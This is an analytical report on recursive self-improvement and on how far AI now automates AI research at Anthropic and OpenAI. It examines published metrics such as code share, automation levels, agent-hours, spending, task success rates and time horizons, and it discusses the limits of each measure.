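# Recursive self-improvement in AI development: current evidence and engineering problems

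## What recursive self-improvement means and how an AI model is built

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems develop better AI systems, which in turn develop better ones. The British mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He observed that designing machines is itself an intellectual task, so a machine that outdid people at every intellectual task would also design better machines than people could. Those machines would design still better ones, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion", a term still in use.

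Recursive self-improvement was only an idea for decades, but AI systems have now become integral to research at the leading AI companies, according to *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a workshop report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. In one of the more exact early proposals, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a machine that would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would make it more intelligent (Schlak, 2026, *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?*). Such proofs are extremely hard to construct. Today's systems mostly make a change, run it, and keep it if a score goes up. These trials use computing power, and their results are only as reliable as the test that produces the score.

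### Three things under one name

Good's argument concerned a machine that needs no human help. People now also use "recursive self-improvement" for weaker arrangements, and it is useful to distinguish three of them.

In the weakest form, AI helps people build AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an account by the company that makes the Claude models, places this stage in 2023 to 2025, when staff directed the work throughout, asking chatbots for short pieces of code and copying the output into their text editors.

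In a stronger arrangement, AI leads parts of the work under supervision. A person gives a goal to an agent, which is an AI model that runs code and uses tools over many steps to finish a task. The agent works out the method, and may pass hours of work to other agents, before a person checks the result. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, describes the worry that AI will slide from a system that "collaborates" to one that "leads", making consequential decisions such as which direction research should take.

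In full recursive self-improvement, humans do none of the work in the cycle. Anthropic describes it as a system "capable of fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor", and says nobody has built one.

Public discussion often blurs these distinctions. Tang Jie, the founder of the Chinese AI company Zhipu, said in September 2026 that full self-improvement was still far off, but that a loop in which the model optimises the system and the system serves the model had begun. Tang's evidence was that an agent running on the company's GLM-5.3 model had done most of the work of getting a sister model running on Chinese-made chips within two weeks. That work is AI-led engineering, because it makes a model cheaper or easier to run, which may help the next round of research, but does not make the model more capable. Zitong Yang, who wrote a Stanford doctoral thesis on self-improving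 AI, takes a stricter view in Schlak's article, arguing that people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and that AI is still too poor a judge of its own results for the process to count as genuine self-improvement.

In *Six milestones for AI automation*, Cotra (2026) counts AI research as fully automated if the leading company could fire its entire technical staff and lose less than 25% of its rate of progress, a threshold Cotra admits is arbitrary. Cotra also sets three related milestones. At "adequacy", AI systems could make some progress without humans, even if with great difficulty. At "parity", removing the AI would slow progress more than removing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would speed up progress, as removing human players from chess would already improve play.

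This test is useful because it separates how much machines contribute from whether they can work without people. Tractors and harvesters account for most of a modern farm's yield, yet without people they would stand idle. Similarly, AI could write nearly all of a company's code and the company could still fall short of adequacy. Cotra guessed in April 2026 that agents left to themselves would get stuck within weeks, though Cotra would not have been shocked to be wrong. No company will run the experiment, however, so the first to reach adequacy may do so unnoticed. More ordinary evidence is consistent with Cotra's guess. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, gave agents a complete research project and concluded that AI remains far from automating the field.

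Research papers have a vocabulary problem of their own, with "self-refine", "self-reward", "self-play" and "self-evolve" covering very different ambitions. Two axes help to sort them. One is what the system improves:

- its behaviour in deployment, as when a model redrafts its own answer;
- its policy (the learned rule by which it picks outputs), as when a model trains on examples it generated;
- its evaluator, the test, metric or judge that decides whether a proposed change is an improvement;
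- the research process itself.

The other axis is how closed the loop is, ranging from a person approving each round to nobody being involved. Full recursive self-improvement needs the far end of both axes. A model that redrafts its own essay ten times runs a completely closed loop, but the essay soon stops getting better and the model itself doesn't change. Agents that carry out AI research are working on the right object, but the loop is open if a person picks the questions. Closing it requires a substitute for that person's judgement, which can be strong, like a program that checks formal proofs, or weak, like a model's opinion of its own work.

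### How a frontier model is built

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. To build one, a company first collects text, code and other material, removes duplicates and junk, and decides what proportions to mix the rest in. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) notes that synthetic data, which is generated by AI models, is a growing part of this process.

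Pretraining comes next. The model begins as a network of billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and its task is to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word) in a passage. After each batch of text the training program nudges the weights so that the tokens which actually came next would have been more probable. The measure of success is the loss, the average over *N* tokens of the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right one:

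$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A lower loss *L* is better. Researchers often quote perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power *L*. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes loss as a measure of how well the raw model compresses the information in text, and says researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength after pretraining.

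The raw model continues documents, but it does not yet reliably follow instructions, let alone finish a long task. It learns to do much of this through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader may be a set of software tests, a check against a known answer or another model. According to Kaplan, the skills taught at this stage include solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Pretraining loss does not measure these abilities, so two models with the same loss can differ widely in what they can do.

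Throughout this process, staff evaluate successive versions of the model. They test them on benchmarks, which are standard sets of scored tasks, and look for dangerous abilities and bad behaviour before release. Serving, also called inference, means running copies of the finished model for users, including the company's own researchers. An agent doing AI research is also a served model. Running the agent, running the experiments it launches and serving paying customers all use the company's supply of chips.

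Compute, code and ideas are used at different points in building and running a model. Compute, meaning processing power, goes into the pretraining run, the practice attempts of reinforcement learning, the many smaller experiments that precede a big run, and serving the model to users. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* lists compute allocation among three things the public should be able to track. Every stage uses code, including the programs that filter data, spread training across thousands of chips, grade attempts and answer users. Ideas determine what to try, such as a new network design or a better way to score an attempt.

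People disagree about how much new ideas matter to AI progress. Anthropic argues that breakthroughs like the Transformer, the network design behind current frontier models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI that is good at the fixing can drive much of the progress. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but older interviews partly support it. The researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their work as a loop of hypothesis, experiment and result, in which hypotheses come quickly and implementation takes most of the time. They considered both crucial, so automating implementation would still leave researchers with the crucial work of coming up with hypotheses.

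### Six phases of work and six levels of automation

To say how far AI has taken over, one needs a list of what there is to take over. The American government's occupational database, O\*NET, describes about 1,000 jobs, but its tasks for computer scientists are as vague as analysing problems to develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software". Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) offers a finer list of more than sixty tasks, which the research institute drew up from the literature and its own brainstorming. Envisioning's *O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a glossary entry, names the six phases into which the tasks fall. An example of each:

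- **Decide:** choose whether a new reinforcement learning recipe deserves a larger trial.
- **Design:** settle what the recipe has to beat, and on which metric.
- **Build:** write the code for the experiment.
- **Run:** watch the training run, catch a fault as it emerges and get the run healthy again.
- **Analyse:** work out why the resulting model did badly on one benchmark.
- **Communicate:** write a memo with the main findings.

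These phases recur across the stages of model building. Epoch AI decided against sorting tasks by pretraining, later training and inference, partly because a task such as writing experiment code would appear under all three. It also split tasks when AI would plausibly take over their parts at very different times, and gave the most detail on work that requires "taste", because people disagree most about whether AI can supply it.

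Each task then gets a rating from 0 to 5. In Epoch's wording, divided here between the machine's part and the person's:

| Level | Name | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL0 | Not used | Adds nothing | All of the work |
| AL1 | Marginal | Occasionally convenient for lookups, brainstorming or polishing write-ups | The same people do the work in the same way |
| AL2 | Assists | Meaningful speed-ups or improvements to parts of the task | Mostly drive, and review everything |
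| AL3 | Collaborates | Large chunks, under close human direction | Still make the calls and stitch things together |
| AL4 | Leads | Most of the task, end to end, from a high-level ask | Supervise, course-correct and approve outputs |
| AL5 | Autonomous | The task end to end | Little or nothing |

Epoch's post identifies the levels by number alone. The "AL" labels appear in coverage of Anthropic, which adopted the scale to grade its own research in September 2026. 吕 (2026), in *Anthropic公开AI研发自动化数据，透明化压力给到OpenAI等竞品*, an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, relays the company's example of AL4, in which a data pipeline fails overnight and an engineer gives Claude the failure report and asks it to fix the problem. Claude reads the logs, finds the cause, writes and tests a repair, handles new problems as they arise, reruns the pipeline, compares the results and writes up what happened.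 At AL3, the engineer would direct and connect these steps. Anthropic placed about a quarter of its AI research and development at AL4, and none of the work it measured at AL5.

Any claim that AI now "leads" depends mainly on the line between AL3 and AL4, which is a matter of judgment. Epoch AI calls its own ratings quite subjective, and 吕 reports that Anthropic admits the same about this boundary. AL5 also falls slightly short of a full cycle, because it allows a little human involvement and a full cycle allows none. A deeper problem with any list of the tasks people do now is that AI may not need the same tasks. Agents that share information in some other way may never need the memo, and new kinds of checking may appear that no human team has had to do. AI might also make progress by a route unlike present research, which the list would miss.

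### Why a fast part does not make a fast whole

Even perfect ratings would not say how much faster research goes. Gene Amdahl, a computer architect at IBM, gave the reason in 1967, in an argument about computers with many processors. Let a job take one unit of time, and let *p* be the share of that time which a new tool makes *s* times faster. The untouched part still takes 1 − *p*, and the accelerated part now takes *p*/*s*. The whole job therefore speeds up by a factor of

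$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Once a tool is fast, applying it to more of a job saves more time than making it faster. Suppose half the work becomes 10 times faster. The job then takes 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 of the old time, an overall speedup of 1/0.55, or about 1.8. Making that half 100 times faster raises the speedup only to 1.98, and even an infinitely fast tool could not raise it past 2, because the other half still takes as long as before. Extending the original tenfold gain to 90% of the work raises the speedup to about 5.3.

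Anthropic reports that as its staff pushed more code through the organisation, human review became a new bottleneck. Compute is another limit, because a training run that needs three weeks on a given set of chips takes three weeks however quickly someone wrote its code. *A breakdown of AI capability levels focused on AI R&D labor acceleration* defines a fivefold acceleration of labour as help worth as much to a company as having its employees work five times faster, and cautions that research would not necessarily go five times faster as a result.

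The formula assumes that the job stays the same, but in practice it changes. Anthropic's staff also use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done, such as exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up. Counting that extra work in *p* would overstate the gain, because it took up none of the original time. The share *p* can also rise as agents take on review and analysis, and forecasts of compounding growth depend heavily on how far it rises.

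Two measures of the models themselves recur in this debate. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a stated reliability, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person needs. METR, the testing organisation that developed the measure, hired programmers and timed them. One task, speeding up a tool for simulating financial trades, took people about eight hours, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. A capabilities index combines many benchmarks into a single scale, which can track models over years in which individual tests become too easy. Epoch AI's version is the ECI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on it in November 2026, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Anthropic keeps its own index, the AECI.

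## Counting how much of the work AI does

Anthropic and OpenAI publish measures of how much AI contributes to their own research. They use different units (lines of code, graded tasks, hours of running time, dollars, tokens), and any of these numbers can be large even when AI's contribution to the research is modest.

### Lines of code

The simplest count is the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes. The share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released an early version of its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic reports that the share had passed 80% by May 2026. In a securities filing that October, the company said Claude made over 90% of code contributions in September, according to the news outlet Infobae.

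The May figure covers only lines merged to production (the codebase behind the company's live systems), and it credits Claude only with lines that Anthropic can trace to the model. The tracing has gaps, and some of the untraced lines come from ordinary software that generates files automatically, so people typed less than the remaining fifth. Anthropic's leaders had already publicly given a figure of 90% or more, but they included scripts and experimental code. A change of definition can therefore shift the share by about ten points, as much as the apparent rise between May and September. Claude's share may well have risen over the summer, but these two figures aren't enough to show that it did.

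Near the top of the scale, a share also stops registering change. Suppose an engineer keeps typing exactly as much code as in 2024 and Claude supplies everything else. If the total is now *V* times the 2024 level, Claude's share is

$$1 - \frac{1}{V}$$

If an engineer's output has doubled, Claude's share of the code is 50%. At 8 times the old output the share is 87.5%, and at 45 times it is 97.8%. Between 8 and 45 times, the amount of code grows more than fivefold, but Claude's share rises by only about ten points.

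Code volume is the better guide to change, and Anthropic has published two very different figures for it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day as in 2024. Output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024, began to climb in 2025 when Claude started running code instead of only suggesting it, and climbed faster in 2026 as agents worked alone for longer. The same account elsewhere gives the eightfold rise relative to 2021–2025, a somewhat higher baseline because output was already growing in 2025, so the 8 is best read as a round number. According to Infobae's report on the October filing, daily code contributed per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level.

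The two figures may not use the same measure. If they do, output per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter, after taking about eighteen months to rise eightfold. But one figure covers code that the typical engineer *merged*, while the other covers code *contributed* per engineer, which might include scripts and experiments that never reach production. The per-engineer figure might also be an average, which a few very heavy users of agents can pull far above the typical engineer's output. Some of the gap between the figures is probably real growth, since agents at both Anthropic and OpenAI were running for many more hours by late summer than in the spring.

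At 8 times the 2024 volume, with up to 20% of lines not credited to Claude, the uncredited code could be as much as 1.6 times everything an engineer merged in 2024. At 45 times the volume, with up to 10% uncredited, it could be as much as 4.5 times. Engineers who mostly direct agents are surely not typing four times as much as they used to. Either Claude's share was well above 90% by then, or the count includes a lot of untraced or automatically generated code. Without a shared definition of what is counted, it would be a mistake to plot 8 and 45 on the same line.

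Neither figure measures the value of the code. Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, though it says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed in a post that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes low-value code so easy to produce. Some of the extra code is clearly valuable. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that cut one class of software errors at Anthropic by a factor of a thousand, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But nobody would otherwise have done that work, so the fixes added code without freeing anyone's time.

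Code volume has also grown sharply outside AI research. GitHub, which hosts much of the world's software, recorded about a billion commits (saved sets of code changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was recording 275 million a week, or roughly 14 billion a year.

### Grading the work task by task

Research also includes planning, watching training runs and interpreting results, and counting code leaves out most of this. Anthropic's automation index, which grades work on Epoch AI's scale, is meant to cover all of the work.

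IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology news site, describes the procedure. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, of which 378 are at the finest level and the rest are broader headings, so each of the finest categories stands for about 40 sampled tasks. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the work and how much AI took part. A separate Claude model read the findings and assigned the automation levels. The index weights tasks by human working time, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In effect, the headline figure adds up the weights *w* of all the tasks at AL4 or above:

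$$\text{share led by AI} = \sum_{i:\ \text{level}_i \ge 4} w_i, \qquad \sum_i w_i = 1$$

In August 2026, 26% of Anthropic's research and development work was at AL4 or higher, up from less than 1% in February. Over 90% was at AL3 ("collaborates") or higher and none was at AL5, so nearly two thirds of the work was at AL3.

The result depends heavily on the weights, and "human working time" can mean the hours people spent before AI or the hours they spend now. Suppose a team used to spend 50 hours a week writing experiment code, 30 analysing results and 20 deciding what to try. AI comes to lead the coding, which now takes the team 5 hours of supervision, and nothing else changes. AI leads 50% of the work if the activities are weighted by their original hours, 9% (5 hours out of 55) if they are weighted by current hours, and 33% if they are weighted equally. With current hours, successful automation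 can lower the index, because people spend less time on a task as AI gets better at it, and the task then counts for less. Original hours are the right weights for Amdahl's law, since the *p* in that formula is a share of the original time. Current hours are better for describing how staff spend their week.

The rater is the other weak point. The judgement between AL3 and AL4 is one that Claude is making about Claude. Suppose 90% of the work truly sits at AL3 or above, a share *t* of the total truly belongs at AL4, and the rater wrongly promotes a fraction *f* of the AL3 work but makes no other mistakes. It will then report

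$$t + f\,(0.9 - t)$$

If the rater mistakes one AL3 task in twenty for AL4, a reported AL4 share of 26% corresponds to a true share of about 23%. If it mistakes one in five, the true share is only 10%. Errors in the other direction change the reported share less, because there is less AL4 work to misrate. If the rater rated a fifth of it too low, a true share of about a third would be reported as 26%.

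Lenient rating could explain the current level more easily than the rise since February. A consistently lenient rater would have graded plenty of AL3 work as AL4 in February too, but that month's figure was below 1%. This argument is weaker if little work was near the AL4 threshold in February, or if a different version of Claude did the rating then. A threshold also makes gradual change look abrupt. If 25% of the work moved from AL3 to AL4 and the rest stayed the same, the average grade rose by a quarter of a level on a five-step scale.

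Having people grade a sample of the tasks blind would do much to show how far the rater can be trusted. Anthropic has run a similar check on another measure, in which a Claude judge compares the next step Claude proposes in a research session with the step the researcher actually took. In 127 cases chosen because the researcher's step was already strong, the judge preferred Claude's proposal only about 20% of the time, so it was not simply favouring Claude. However, judging which of two steps is better is a different skill from judging who led a task, so this result is only weak evidence about whether the rater is lenient at the AL3/AL4 line.

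A reader commenting on Redwood Research's blog called the fraction of work that AI does a relatively useless measure, because AI changes which tasks there are to do. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found employees taking up "meta-work", which means building tools to see what their agents are doing and monitoring chains of agents. Such work will appear in a task list drawn from July's records but would not appear in one from two years earlier. This is a good reason not to read the 26% as the share of the old job that AI has taken over, but it doesn't make the index useless for tracking the present job.

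### Hours of running time

OpenAI has mainly measured how much its researchers use agents, counting in agent-workdays of eight hours of an agent running. Until June 2026, agents in the research organisation ran for fewer total hours than people worked. By mid-August they ran for 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). OpenAI published a second report in November. The Rundown AI gives that report's October figure as 5.7 agent-workdays per researcher per day, an elevenfold increase from about half a workday. More than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once.

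Anthropic's nearest equivalent comes from Wilmers and colleagues, who found that by August, interactive agents, which work in a session with a person, logged six hours for every hour employees worked. The three ratios have different denominators, though they look alike.

| | OpenAI, mid-August | OpenAI, via The Rundown AI, October | Wilmers and colleagues, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent time per unit of human time | 3.1 | 5.7 | 6 |
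| Human side of the ratio | A workday of labour | One researcher, per day | An hour worked by an employee |
| People covered | The research organisation | Researchers | Anthropic employees |

The change from 3.1 to 5.7 is growth of 84% in about two months if both figures compare agents with a standard working day. But agents can run at weekends, when most people don't work. If the October average covers all seven days, each researcher's agents do about 40 agent-workdays a week against five human ones, a ratio of 8. OpenAI also counts anyone in its research organisation as a "researcher", including people who build infrastructure or manage projects, and its August figures cover most but not all agent use.

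Even a perfectly consistent count of hours would be a poor measure of output. An agent that finishes a job in one hour instead of four has become more useful, but it adds a quarter as much to the total. Ten agents trying the same problem add ten times as much as one, even if the researcher throws away nine of the answers. The count may also include idle time. In interactive sessions at Anthropic, agents spend 80% of the time waiting for a person to reply, according to a company study cited in *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026). Dominguez describes the six agent hours as hours of work. If they include the waiting, the agents did about 1.2 hours of work for every human hour.

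The agents wait because people cannot keep up with them. Wilmers and colleagues estimate that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, and they conclude that human attention now limits what agents can deliver. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, points out that the study never discusses whether keeping the agents busy matters to the business. The same criticism applies to the agent-workday, because managers can raise that number by asking everyone to launch more agents, even if the amount of checked, usable research stays the same.

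### Dollars and tokens

Spending has grown faster than running time. The median person in OpenAI's research organisation used more than $600 of AI a day in mid-August and $2,400 a day in October. At 250 working days a year, the October rate is $600,000 a year per researcher. OpenAI values this use at the list prices it charges outside customers, which may differ from its own cost of running the models. Switching to a more expensive model will also raise the figure, even if the amount of work stays the same.

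The fourfold rise in spending and the smaller rise in running time may reflect different people's use. The spending figure is a median, so it tracks the typical researcher, while running time is a total or an average, which heavy users affect most. Agent use at OpenAI is very uneven. In August, the researcher at the 90th percentile was spending more than $7,000 a day, over eleven times the median. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users were reaching $23,000 a day by November. The October median may have jumped because ordinary researchers began using agents the way the heaviest users had in the summer, or because each hour of agent time now uses more tokens or more expensive ones.

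Token counts go back further than the other measures. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that median token use was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025 in the research department, 27 times higher in engineering and 13 times higher in legal. These figures compare active users with their own department's earlier level, so a department that had barely begun using AI in November could show a large multiple.

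OpenAI sorted its agents' output tokens by purpose, using Epoch AI's six phases of research work. In January, code for research and infrastructure dominated. By August, every category had grown, notably technical help and monitoring of training runs, but high-level planning was still a very small fraction of the total.

The token count is weak evidence that agents do little planning, though OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities. A decision to drop an experiment takes one sentence, while the code for running it may take thousands of lines. Even if agents made every important decision, planning would be a small share of their tokens. In the November interviews, researchers credited people with the ideas they were asked about behind the GPT-6 Astra model, but said that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped to produce key insights about pretraining for that model's successor,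 GPT-6.2 Astra. An insight of that kind might take up a few hundred tokens.

One of OpenAI's indicators avoids the problem by tracking how often researchers ask colleagues for help. Several teams used to hold office hours where researchers could bring their broken experiments. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to one of the main internal technical support channels also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where those questions went instead. This decline is better evidence than token counts that agents are replacing human work, though only for troubleshooting. It doesn't show whether the agents' answers are as good as the colleagues' were.

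### What each company discloses

Agent hours are the only measure in these disclosures that is nearly comparable between the two companies. Anthropic grades how far AI leads each kind of work, while OpenAI reports how much AI its researchers use. OpenAI also reports how often agents succeed at what researchers give them, but those figures are evidence of task performance. A company could score high on AI use and low on AI leadership if its agents ran all day on small, closely directed jobs. The reverse might happen if agents led a few large projects but ran for only a few hours.

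OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (2026) sorts its measures into inputs, process and outputs, and rightly places agent usage under inputs. The outputs it lists are lines of code changed, experiments run and a capabilities index, but the first two still measure activity more than progress. In August the number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since OpenAI began tracking it in January 2025, though the company notes that its supply of compute had also grown significantly.

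Outsiders have had some access to the evidence behind the published numbers. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the testing organisation extensive access but kept the right to remove non-public information from the result. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to disclose that redactions had been made. Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other AI developers. This reason is plausible, and it will apply to almost any evidence good enough to settle the question. Readers can give weight to METR's judgement, but they cannot reproduce the reasoning behind it. Anthropic says it plans to go further by embedding evaluators from several outside organisations to monitor measures such as the automation index. OpenAI has argued that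 the law should require it and other companies to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement.

Statements from other developers are harder to compare with these. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, told investors in October 2024 that AI generated more than a quarter of Google's new code, which engineers then reviewed and accepted. That figure is two years old and covers all of Google, most of which does not build frontier models, so it can't be used to estimate the share at Google DeepMind today. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta offered only a forecast, in April 2025, that AI would be doing perhaps half of development within a year. From China, Tang Jie's account of an agent doing most of the work of moving a Zhipu model to Chinese-made chips covers only that project, not the rest of the company's work.

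## Testing how well agents do research tasks

Companies measure the quality of agents' work by reviewing tasks their own staff gave them, while outside testers give several models the same tasks and grade the results. The two approaches produce very different results. Without human help, OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks its researchers give them. Yet in METR's tests, one of OpenAI's models can finish tasks that take a person about a week.

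### Tasks that OpenAI's researchers delegate

In October 2026, agents at OpenAI completed 46% of delegated two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). On four-to-eight-hour tasks, the rate rose from 13% to 35%, which is higher than the March rate for two-to-four-hour tasks.

The hours are estimates of how long a person would have needed, because nobody did the same tasks by hand. For its September report, OpenAI used an "agentic classifier", an AI system that examines a session and decides whether the agent succeeded. The company changed its method for the November comparison, so the figures in the two reports are not directly comparable.

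The September analysis also left out every session whose outcome was uncertain. Let *u* be the share of uncertain sessions and *r* the success rate among the rest. The true success rate then lies somewhere between

$$r(1-u) \quad\text{and}\quad r(1-u)+u$$

If a fifth of sessions had uncertain outcomes and half of the rest succeeded, the true success rate could be anywhere from 40% to 60%. The uncertain sessions are also probably not typical. It usually takes minutes to see whether a repaired program works, but it may take weeks to learn whether advice about which idea to pursue was right. Leaving out uncertain sessions therefore tends to remove the work that depends most on judgement.

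A bigger difficulty is that researchers choose which tasks to delegate, and OpenAI cautions that their choices may have changed between March and October. Success rates vary widely by type of work. From 1 August to 18 October, agents succeeded unaided at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. If agents were given only these two types of task, and the share of monitoring tasks rose from zero to 39%, the overall success rate would rise from 25% to 46% without any improvement in the agents, an increase nearly as large as the one reported.

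Conversely, people may give agents harder work as they come to trust them. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found that the share of individual Codex users who had made at least one request for a task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. Sorting tasks by length removes some of this effect, but two three-hour tasks can differ a lot in difficulty. The cleanest check would be to give the October agents a fixed sample of the March tasks.

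Success without help is also a strict standard. OpenAI found in September that in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months, a person had to correct, redirect or take over from the agent at least once. If the same was true in March, when agents finished 13% of these tasks alone, they finished more than 26% in total, with or without help. How much time the help takes matters as much as how often agents need it. A one-line correction halfway through a six-hour task still leaves most of the time saved, provided that somebody is watching when the agent goes wrong.

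OpenAI announced in the same report that it had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition sets no success rate and allows for human direction, so an agent can meet it and still fail most half-day tasks without that direction.

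### Sessions that Claude grades

Anthropic reports a much higher success rate. It sorts sessions with its coding agent into trivial, routine and substantial tasks, and open-ended problems, where the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude succeeded in 76% of the open-ended sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. In one of these sessions, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text and access to the cluster, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found the debugging flag responsible. This took about two hours, while Anthropic would normally expect it to take two or three days.

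The 76% is not evidence that Anthropic's agents are better than OpenAI's. Anthropic groups tasks by how open-ended they are, while OpenAI groups them by how long they take, and an open-ended problem may take an hour or a month. Staff at both companies choose which tasks to give an agent. A Claude model grades Anthropic's sessions and counts one as successful if the agent clearly did what the user asked without needing corrections.

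That criterion relies on users to notice mistakes, and Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) gives reason to doubt that they always do. In this randomised trial, 50 professional analysts worked through a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, making decisions that often had more than one reasonable answer. The researchers randomly assigned the option that the agent would favour, so the agent's options cannot have been systematically better than the alternatives, but the analysts went with them 86% of the time. Accepting one of several reasonable options is less serious than accepting an error, so the trial does not show that the 76% is inflated. But in a session without corrections, the user may have just gone along with the agent.

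### Choosing the next step

Anthropic has also tested research judgement, the ability to choose which problems to work on, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. It took real sessions from January to March 2026 in which a researcher and Claude investigated an open-ended question, such as why a model scored badly on a benchmark. In each session, it found a moment when the researcher went in the wrong direction for a while. It then showed various Claude models the session up to that moment and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged their answers.

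Across 129 such moments, the judge preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview, its best in April 2026. Anthropic acknowledges that this is not a like-for-like comparison of model and human judgement, because it picked moments where the researcher's choice had room for improvement. Almost any sensible alternative to such a choice has a good chance of looking better.

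The figure was only about 20%, as mentioned earlier, in the 127 moments where the researcher had chosen well. Let *q* be the share of a researcher's decisions that are detours, and suppose that the other decisions are all like the strong ones. If both rates apply to the same model, its suggestion would win in a fraction

$$0.64\,q + 0.20\,(1-q)$$

of cases. If one decision in ten is a detour, the model wins about 24% of the time. To win half the time, it would need researchers to go astray in 68% of their decisions. Real sessions also contain plenty of middling choices that neither sample covers, so 24% is only a rough indication, but it is a long way from 64%.

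Hindsight probably widens the gap between the two results. The judge knows how the researcher's step turned out, but nobody tried the model's step. This gives the model's step an advantage when the researcher's step failed and a disadvantage when it succeeded.

The comparison between models is more informative, because both faced the same kind of difficult moment under the same rules. With 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of about plus or minus eight points, so the 13-point improvement is probably real, though its size is uncertain. An agent that scores 64% on detours could be useful well before it could replace anyone, because a researcher who suspects that an investigation has gone wrong can ask it for a second opinion and ignore poor advice. An agent working alone would have to recognise its own bad plans.

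### Time horizons

METR avoids the problem of changing delegation by giving every model the same suite of tasks. To find a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. In a standard form of this curve, the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t* is

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

where *h* is the time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%.

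In March 2024, Claude Opus 3 had a horizon of about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 reached about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours. METR published its latest results in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), relaying a report by The Information, puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about one working week, doubling every 3.6 months.

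Horizons this long are hard to measure because models now fail few of the available tasks. The fit needs failures as well as successes to find the task length at which the chance of success drops to 50%. If a model solves nearly everything in the suite, that length could be just beyond the longest tasks or far beyond them. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that models had reached this point by March. The suite had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long they take humans instead of measuring it. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6's horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. If horizons double every four months, the two ends of that range are more than a year of progress apart. For the later Mythos Preview, METR reported only that the horizon was at least 16 hours.

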